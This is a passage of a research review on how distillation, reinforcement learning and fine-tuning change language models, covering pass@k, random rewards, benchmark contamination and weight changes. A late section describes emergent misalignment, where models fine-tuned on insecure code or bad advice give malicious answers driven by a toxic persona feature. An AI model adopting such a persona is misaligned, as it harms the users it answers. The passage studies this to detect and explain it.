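This equals the KL divergence at that position when averaged over the student's choices. Suppose the student chose a token it had given a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives that token 0.05, the loss is 2.30 and the update makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the loss is −0.47 and the update makes it more likely. A 1,000-token response thus provides 1,000 scores, compared with one in ordinary RL. But the scores measure agreement with the teacher, and nobody checks whether the final answer is right.

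### Better teachers that teach less

A stronger teacher often doesn't help more. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran seven student–teacher pairs for 200 updates each. The loss fell by an average of 96.2% with the two teachers made by further RL on the student itself, but by only 25.1% with the five larger teachers, where progress stalled early. The table shows the largest fall in the loss at any point in each of the five mathematics runs.

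| Student | Teacher | Initial loss | Largest fall in loss | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B (the student after more RL) | 0.455 | 96.3% | 12.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-7B | 0.210 | 37.7% | 6.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.136 | 34.3% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RL on mathematics | 0.263 | 65.1% | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 0.099 | 30.4% | 2.1 |

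The student came closest to matching JustRL-1.5B, even though that teacher had the highest initial loss of any, meaning its outputs were the furthest from the student's, so the distance between outputs can't alone explain these figures. The result may depend instead on how far the student's weights have to move. Zhao and colleagues prove that distillation can recover a teacher whose weights are close enough to those of a student with the same architecture. They also observed that the gradient weakened early with larger teachers, but say they have not established why.

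Distillation can improve accuracy even when the loss plateaus. The largest gain, 22.8 points, came from a larger teacher, although the loss stopped falling well before the student matched it. Both that teacher and Skywork-7B had received extra RL, and each helped more than teachers of the same size without it.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern and investigated it by running distillation backwards. The student was JustRL-1.5B, and the teacher was the same model before RL. The student fell back almost exactly to its pre-RL performance. It fell to the same level when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, even though that model scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The student evidently learned the teacher's way of reasoning, whether or not it was better than its own.

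Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher needs a reasoning style compatible with the student's and something new to teach. When the styles don't match, they recommend SFT on the teacher's responses before distillation. This clearly helped with one pair of Qwen models. When Zhao and colleagues tried it with two pairs, it made no difference for one, and the other scored 40.2% with it and 42.7% without it. So the two conditions explain past failures but do not yet reliably predict which remedy will work.

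### Training only on problems the student fails

The student's mistakes may also hurt training, since the teacher scores each token based on text that may already contain errors. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 904 competition problems that it solved at most 75% of the time. Its token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy fell below the untrained student's in all eight configurations they counted. If the configurations were independent, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

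They were not fully independent, and two of the eight were not on-policy distillation. Most of the tests used only 30 problems. Three runs of the same configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, and the untrained student's accuracy ranged from 40.0% to 46.7%. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

The cause is uncertain too. To check their software, Yang and colleagues distilled a 0.5-billion-parameter model on easier problems and raised its accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2%. But that run changed the student, the teacher and the task as well as the difficulty. The main experiments mostly used Qwen3-4B as the teacher for Qwen3-1.7B, and a similar pairing gained only 2.1 points in the table above, where the problems were not limited to hard ones. Training the same student on problems it usually solves would show whether difficulty is the cause.

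In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that the teacher's guidance leads the student toward correct answers. They sampled many continuations of partial answers to estimate how often each possible next token led to a correct result. They used these estimates to calculate the update that would most improve the student's chance of success, then compared its direction with the teacher's. A score of 1 means the two directions agree, and 0 means they are unrelated. For Qwen3-1.7B on yes-or-no reading questions, the average score was 0.058 on wrong responses and 0.001 on right ones. The teacher's guidance was more useful when the student was wrong, but it had little to do with correctness in either case.

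Response length might reconcile the two findings. Li and colleagues let a teacher finish solutions that a student had begun. The teacher was 37 points more accurate than the student when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate when it took over after 16,000. Reading questions need short answers, while competition problems can take many thousands of tokens, by which time it may be too late to correct an early mistake. However, Armandpour and colleagues saw the same advantage for wrong responses in a few case studies on competition mathematics, so length probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

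### How several explanations can be right

Within particular set-ups, these experiments isolate the effects of including very hard examples in SFT data, which model wrote the responses, how many distinct responses there were, and, on weaker evidence, how fresh the responses were. They do not establish what makes a good teacher for on-policy distillation, or whether failed problems are harmful in themselves. Nearly all the tasks had answers that a program could check, so it is unclear how far the results apply to teaching a model values.

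Hou and colleagues' results show why researchers can credit different causes without contradicting each other. Starting from one Qwen3-14B response per problem, changing only the writer added 3.8 points, and increasing only the number of responses added 1.8. Changing both added 8.8, which is 3.2 more than the sum of the separate effects. A team studying the writer would therefore measure an effect of 3.8 points with small datasets and 7.0 with large ones.

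Closing a gap between SFT and RL also doesn't necessarily explain it. Lu and colleagues closed one by removing hard examples, and Hou and colleagues closed another by adding responses from a close relative of the model. Both changes may work by keeping the model from imitating answers it would almost never give, and so avoid the same damage. If so, either change would be enough to make SFT match RL in its own setting without necessarily being the reason that RL works.

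## Random rewards and repeated sampling as tests of exploration

If RL works by exploration, a trained model should solve problems that the starting model could not. Average scores cannot show this, because they rise both when a model discovers a new method and when it more often uses one it already had. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by sampling many answers from a model before and after training, and by training it on rewards that contain no information.

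### Counting what a model can solve

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem each time it tries. The chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a model solves each of a benchmark's two problems with probability 0.05 before training. After RL, it solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other.

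| | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@14 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| After RL | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After training, the model's accuracy on a single try is nine times higher, but it solves only half as many problems when given 100 tries. The untrained model does better when both are given 14 or more tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in almost all their experiments. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RL on mathematics, programming or visual reasoning. The RL versions scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than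 its RL version at k = 128. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

With hundreds of tries, a model might guess a numerical answer correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model solved 25 of these problems and reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24. The RL version also solved 25, with valid reasoning on 23. The overall pattern was the same on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck.

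Less varied output explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues sampled the RL version more randomly, so that its outputs were as varied as the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Adding a small KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the starting model, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. This is surprising if staying close to the starting model preserves its abilities.

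A model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat the starting model at every k. The network was therefore capable of more than RL had achieved with it.

### Whether RL can go further

"Cannot solve" is hard to define for a model that gives every possible response some probability. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 tries has a pass@256 of only 2.5%. If RL raised the model's success rate on that problem to 50%, it would have amplified something already present, but for practical purposes the model would have a new ability. We can instead ask how rare successes can be before RL fails to find them.

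Yue and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem in their own RL runs. With eight samples, a correct solution that has probability 0.05 appears at least once on 34% of visits to the problem, and one that has probability 0.001 on fewer than 1%. RL can therefore find uncommon solutions, but it will usually miss very rare ones.

Clipping in PPO and GRPO also slows the growth of rare successes. It removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once that probability has risen by some fraction, often 20%, since the model sampled the batch. For a token with probability 0.02, the incentive disappears at 0.024. At that pace, the token needs at least 21 batches to reach 0.9, even if the model keeps sampling it and getting rewards.

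*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell during standard GRPO training of Qwen3 models but rose with different clipping limits. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) shifts more of the update towards correct responses on problems that the model rarely solves. Compared with fixed limits, it improved pass@1 on three starting models without lowering pass@k, although most of the results come from one run per setting. Both results suggest that some of the narrowing comes from the algorithm, but neither shows that RL can teach a model to solve problems that were previously far out of its reach.

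*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the ceiling itself. Its full title includes the claim that RL with a curriculum can take a model "beyond the base model". A curriculum orders the training problems, typically from easier to harder, so success on one level can make the next level's solutions common enough to sample.

An arithmetic experiment shows how this could work. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated calculations of five or ten steps. After RL with correct rewards, its average score exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. The model was already good at single steps, and small improvements per step compound. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all ten succeed 11% of the time, while a success rate of 98% per step gives 82%. However, beating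 the best of 16 attempts is a weak test, and Llama 3.1 8B did not pass it.

By 2026, the dispute is more about whether narrowing is inevitable than whether it happens. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the starting model. They blamed weak exploration and the lack of multi-turn interaction with an environment, rather than RL in general. Their experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about systems that have had far more RL.

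### A reward that carries no information

If RL mostly amplifies existing behaviour, it may not need accurate rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replacing the usual answer checker with a series of worse signals, ending with random rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
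| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The model started at 49.4% on these mathematics problems. Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points whether the probability of a reward was 70% or 0.1%, and the model stayed unchanged only when the probability was zero.

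Standard theory predicts no learning at all here. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, explain that random errors multiply the learning signal by

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that don't. For a coin flip both are 0.5, so J is zero. Some experiments follow the theory closely. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the researchers inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. Inverting half of them stopped the learning.

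The surprising gains also depended on the model. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse with random rewards. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved more consistently with the other faulty rewards than with random ones.

Qwen2.5-Math also needs little data to improve. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised the 1.5-billion-parameter version's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6% by training on a single problem, which matched the score from training on 1,209 problems. Almost all the other problems they tried one at a time brought gains of about 30 points or more. One of these, about wind pressure on a sail, had a slightly wrong recorded answer of 12.8. A better value is 12.7, which the untrained model already gave in 57.8% of its samples. Wang and colleagues attribute part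 of the improvement, with one problem or with many, to the model learning the expected answer format. When they removed the reward and trained only for more varied output, MATH-500 accuracy still rose by 27.4 points.

### The habit of writing code

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any gain must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues identified writing code as one candidate. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. During training on random rewards, the share with code rose to 95.6%.

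Shao and colleagues tested whether writing code raised accuracy or was just more common on easier questions. They made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," and its accuracy rose by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points, so training that strengthens a model's existing habits will help only if those habits improve its accuracy.

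Code use cannot explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer produced a gain, but rewarding wrong answers still raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before. They suggest that training also reduced other faults, such as repetition. Correct rewards seem to have yet another effect, since under them code use rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language.

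### How clipping could turn noise into a push

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping strengthens these habits. For each token, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and A is the response's reward relative to its group. With random rewards, A is positive as often as it is negative, so pushes up and down cancel on average while ρ stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. Below 0.8, it removes the downward pushes and leaves the upward ones.

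If a token's probability starts at 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, and random updates can carry it past either. If it starts at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit can take effect, and it can only push the probability back up. The same is true of every token that starts above 0.833. Random updates should therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does most of the time.

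Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, when ρ is exactly 1. To test their account, Shao and colleagues either switched clipping off in the software or changed the batch sizes so that each batch of samples produced only one update. Random rewards gave a gain of about 21 points with clipping and no reliable gain without it. But runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed, and some improved a good deal by chance.

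In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In a February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and state that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Remembered test questions

Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had seen the test. They gave it the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether it could reproduce the rest word for word.

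| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, % completed | Llama 3.1 8B, % completed |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, many of which no one could solve from the part shown. It could not complete any problems from the newer tests. Its pre-training data had evidently included the older tests, a problem researchers call contamination.

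The gains from random rewards were also smaller on a newer test. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which was released after the model, every reward except the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each test has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

Contamination and clipping can both be part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely tokens and argue that the likely tokens on MATH-500 belong to memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the retrieval of such answers to particular layers of the network.

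The random calculations were meant as a clean test, since no pre-training data could have contained them. Because exact answers had many decimal places, Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems and little gain on ten-step ones. Rewarding errors quickly ruined the model's performance.

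This is good evidence that random rewards don't improve reasoning in general, but novelty isn't the only difference between the calculations and MATH-500. On the ten-step problems, the model typically gave its tokens a probability of around 0.5. The clipping limits are then 0.4 and 0.6, so the bias towards likely tokens disappears whether or not the model has seen the problems. Shao and colleagues also found that the model remained accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions. Memorised answers would be wrong for the new numbers, although a memorised method could still work.

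Some of the gain may not require either explanation. The untrained Qwen model scored much lower on MATH-500 with its official chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn and the model's reply, than without it. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement from RL only brought the model up to what it could already do without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the random-reward experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt. When the untrained model is badly prompted, some of the gain attributed to training may therefore be achievable by changing the prompt alone.

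### Gains without clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject clipping as the explanation for the gains from random rewards and doubt that contamination is enough to explain them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly on random rewards and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that, with their settings, the unclipped training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction clipping made to it.

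The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs. With random rewards, the unclipped signal is noise that averages out, while a bias can keep moving the model in the same direction. If the updates were independent, noise would grow with the square root of their number and a steady bias would grow in proportion to it. A bias 17 times smaller than the noise in a single update would then match it after about 300 updates. The runs are harder to dismiss, but Shao and colleagues had also seen occasional gains without clipping, so the disagreement is partly about how often those gains occur.

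Chen and colleagues argue that whether random rewards help depends on the model's strength. QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model from the Qwen team, improved with random rewards on past AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated with little improvement. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions also improved. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then dropped sharply as training became unstable.

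These results show that the effect extends beyond Qwen2.5-Math, but they don't rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the Llama model and the teacher model that generated its training data show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. Their main counterexample is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have been trained on the test but did not show similar gains. Shao and colleagues did improve that model with random rewards, though only after 100 steps.

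The theory behind the model-strength account is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues consider a group of G responses, of which n are correct, and calculate how much credit the correct ones lose when coin flips replace accurate rewards:

$$\text{average loss} = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when eight responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so random rewards disrupt training less when the model is nearly always right. But the loss is also 1.75 when only two are correct. In every case, the loss equals all the credit that accurate rewards would have given, so the average push towards correct answers is zero, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why strong models suffer less from random rewards, but not why they would improve.

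Comparing model families cannot show which of their many differences matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore followed a comparison of several models with an experiment that changed the preparation of just one. For the comparison, they trained the models by RL on only eight mathematics problems, using correct rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving on those problems for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct mastered them in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Llama's outputs were more varied throughout, so a lack of variety did not limit its gain. Its reasoning often failed to support its answers, which suggests that it was memorising them.

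Rahman and colleagues then gave the Llama base model more pre-training on mathematics, followed by SFT on detailed reasoning. After both, it could learn from a few examples, from partly wrong labels and from rewards based on its own outputs, all of which had failed before. The SFT was essential, and the extra pre-training increased its effect. This supports the idea that RL depends on a model's existing abilities. For exploration, this means varied samples are of little use unless some contain sound reasoning that training can reinforce.

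### Placebo controls and new tests

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the cause of the gains from random rewards is still unresolved, because the competing studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Researchers could distinguish between two of the explanations by writing new problems that are as easy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as MATH-500 and training the model on random rewards. Its accuracy on the new problems should improve if the gains come from the model's strength, but not if they come from remembered answers.

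Wu and colleagues reproduced the gain with the original set-up, and it would have passed the usual check of repeating a run with new seeds. But without the random-reward run, a researcher would naturally have credited all 29.1 points to correct answers. Subtracting the 21.4 points gained with random rewards doesn't show that correct answers added exactly 7.7. The model behaved differently after the two kinds of training, so correct rewards may have replaced some of the effect of random rewards instead of adding to it.

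The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random rewards as a routine control and testing several model families. Gupta and Joshi add a reward for format alone, benchmarks newer than the model, a check for contamination, and pass@k alongside pass@1. They also recommend reporting results for individual problems, because averages can hide large losses. In one study they describe, pass@1 stayed level or rose when models learned from their own majority answers, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

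In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. They warn that contamination casts doubt on every result with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or AIME 2024, including comparisons between RL methods that did not involve random rewards.

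## What changes inside the network

Researchers can also look for the source of a gain by comparing a network's weights and internal activity before and after training. To test whether a particular change matters, they can undo it in the trained model and see whether the old behaviour returns. This test explains the difference between the two models, but explaining why the training method produced that difference usually takes an experiment on the training itself.

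### How few weights RL changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning (RL). RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed were in almost every layer.

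To test whether the weights that changed during training could produce the gain alone, the researchers repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with an online RL method called PRIME, and froze every weight that had stayed the same the first time. The new models scored slightly higher than the originals, and over 90% of their weights ended up the same as the originals' weights. Freezing weights that would hardly have moved anyway should make little difference, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. Finding out which weights to freeze also takes a full training run.

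Removing the KL penalty from GRPO barely affected the share of unchanged weights, which went from 69.8% to 68.8%. The source of the responses seemed to matter much more:

| Training | Responses similar to the model's own | Weights unchanged, % |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's accepted samples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 91.2 |
| The same in repeated rounds | Yes | 69.4 |
| Offline DPO, Tülu 3 8B | Yes | 81.4 |
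| Ordinary SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | No | 6.8 |
| Offline DPO, Zephyr 7B | No | 7.7 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse mainly because the model already finds the training responses likely, whether the algorithm is SFT or RL. However, several of these models came from different developers, and their training settings may have differed in other ways.

Numerical precision explains part of the sparsity. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than about 0.00006 can disappear in rounding. Near 0.002, the spacing is eight times finer. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the unchanged weights again with a test that allows for this spacing. They found 36% to 92% unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after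 SFT, so RL still left more weights unchanged than SFT did.

But when they raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that it mostly disappears when weights are stored in 32-bit precision, although the model does no better at its task. So weights described as unchanged have often changed too little to register. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the training software they used adds up gradients and stores the optimiser's running averages in 32-bit precision. They conclude that something must also be keeping many of the changes small.

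Sparse updates probably don't explain why training on fresh samples works better, since offline DPO's updates are also sparse and it still usually performs worse than online DPO. The sparsity may just be a by-product of training on familiar responses in small steps.

### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues also asked which weights change. They compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer they examined closely, the overlap between the sets of changed weights was about 0.58 (1 means identical sets), compared with about 0.43 expected by chance.

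Their explanation starts with the small change in the policy that each RL step makes, which limits how far the weights can move. A weight matrix stretches its inputs more in some directions than in others, and the directions of greatest stretch, its principal directions, have the most influence on its output. If a step changes the matrix by ΔW, a standard theorem limits the angle θ through which the top k directions can turn:

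$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\gamma_k}$$

where γ_k is the gap between the k-th largest stretch and the next. Small steps therefore leave the main structure of a pre-trained matrix almost intact. In the models they examined, RL turned these directions much less than SFT did, even when the two methods had produced similar mathematics scores. RL also tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to the principal directions.

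But the bound applies to any small step, so SFT with a low learning rate would satisfy it too. This fits the finding by Rofin and colleagues that SFT rotates a model's internal features less at lower learning rates. The bound also covers only one step, and a training run can have thousands.

To test causation, Zhu and colleagues scrambled the weights of two layers in ways meant to leave outputs unchanged, then ran RL again. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere, so the existing weights evidently determine where changes occur. But scrambling also alters which positions hold small weights, and bfloat16 rounding is less likely to erase updates to small weights. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the principal directions from that of rounding.

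The account did lead to a correct prediction about training methods. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights, and a variant called PiSSA starts those weights from the principal directions. John Schulman and colleagues had suggested that variants such as PiSSA should improve RL further. Zhu and colleagues predicted that they would not, because RL avoids those directions. In their tests on two models, PiSSA was no better than ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier.

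The account makes a prediction about two ways of running RL, but it does not predict when RL will beat SFT or when fresh samples will beat fixed ones. Models trained with offline DPO showed the same small rotations as models trained with RL.

### Toxic neurons that survive training

Studies of internal activity can examine a particular behaviour more directly. An early example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), looked at how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, produce less toxic text.

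They concentrated on the network's MLP layers, which contain its neurons. At each token, such a layer adds up contributions from all its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here x is the network's internal state, k_i determines how strongly neuron i responds to it, v_i is what the neuron adds to the state, and σ is the activation function (not the logistic function used earlier). Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find a direction in the internal state that indicates toxic text, then picked the 128 neurons whose v_i pointed most closely in that direction. Many of these neurons made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one neuron's v_i from the internal state reduced the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 and made general text prediction slightly worse.

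DPO reduced the toxicity score to 0.208, but the toxic neurons' own weights hardly changed. Instead, small changes throughout the earlier layers shifted the internal state so that it activated these neurons less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied k_i by ten for just seven toxic neurons, the score went back up to 0.458. The neurons that promote toxic text are still there after training, which helps explain why safety training can be easy to undo.

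*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee wrote with several new collaborators, found that reducing the activity of toxic neurons accounts for only a small part of DPO's effect. The earlier experiment had seemed to show that DPO works this way. The researchers took four models that had not yet undergone DPO and set selected neurons to their average activity after DPO. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores, measured with a different classifier from the one in the earlier study.

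| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons adjusted | Four larger groups adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Adjusting the toxic neurons produced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The four larger groups contained all the neurons whose output had moved away from the toxic direction, including many that had never promoted toxic words. Adjusting them came close to DPO's effect or exceeded it, probably because the test left out the neurons that had moved slightly towards toxicity, which were nearly half of the total.

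Turning up seven neurons was enough to restore the toxicity, but turning down 256 was far from enough to remove it. An intervention can therefore control a behaviour without reproducing what training did. Neither study compares DPO with another training method, so the results do not show which method would reduce toxicity most. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL constraint makes DPO spread its changes so thinly, but they did not train a model without the constraint.

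### Personas behind broad misalignment

Fine-tuning on one task can also change how a model behaves far outside that task. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o.

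They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their search had four steps:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code and recorded its activity on 44 test questions before and after.
2. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
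3. They tested these features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it.
4. They examined the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the greatest control over misalignment.

The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment corresponded to a toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Steering showed that the feature can cause the behaviour, which a rise in its activity alone could not have shown.

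Wang and colleagues also found that prior safety training made more difference with RL than with SFT. When they used SFT on bad advice, versions of GPT-4o with and without safety training became about equally misaligned. When they used RL to reward bad answers, the version of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the version with it. They suggest that the starting model matters more in on-policy training, which would make sense because RL can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. But the SFT and RL experiments used different models, so the difference may not come from the training method.

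The toxic persona feature can serve as a warning of misalignment. It distinguished the misaligned models from the others in the study, and its activity sometimes rose before tests of the model's answers revealed a problem. But developers can measure that activity only once training has begun, so they cannot use it to choose between two untried recipes.

A feature found by comparing models before and after fine-tuning might describe the result without being what made it possible. To address this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning, then compares interventions on them with interventions on random directions. It concludes that fine-tuning uses a persona the model already had, which could explain why broad misalignment is so easy to learn.

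In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with these features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones close to their original rates. The team searched a million web documents for text associated with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This work goes further than most towards explaining why a narrow dataset has broad effects, though it concerns a harm from training rather than an unexplained gain.

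### Layers that retrieve remembered answers

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* applies similar methods to one of the gains in the random-reward experiments. It examines Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after RL with faulty rewards to test whether the gain comes from the model recalling answers from its pre-training data.

During training on incorrect rewards, the correct answers to MATH-500 questions became more predictable to the model, while the full text of the questions and answers became less predictable. This was one sign of recall. For Llama and OLMo models, both the answers and the full text became less predictable.

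To locate the change, the researchers selected questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. They copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and checked how often this produced the right answer. Together with other measurements, the results suggested that recall begins in layers 18 to 20.

They then restored the original weights in the MLP parts of those three layers of the trained model. Accuracy on the selected MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. The original model scored 78%, so restoring the weights removed 12 of the 20 points gained. On selected questions from LiveMathBench, a newer test, accuracy stayed at 70%. When they kept only the changes in layers 18 to 22, accuracy on Minerva was 46%, below the original model's 50%. The three layers contribute to the gain but can't produce it by themselves.

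The choice of questions weakens the result. The researchers took a change from a wrong answer to a right one as a sign that the model had remembered the answer, but better formatting or a lucky sample could produce the same change. The original model scored 78% on questions it was supposed to have got wrong, which suggests that chance played a part.

A more selective test avoids some of this problem. The researchers trained a detector on activity in layer 19 and weakened the associated neurons only when the detector flagged a question as probably remembered. It flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had gone from wrong to right, and weakening the neurons made the model fail 19 of the 128. The detector flagged none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. This is good evidence that some of the gains depend on recall, although most of the 128 answers stayed correct.

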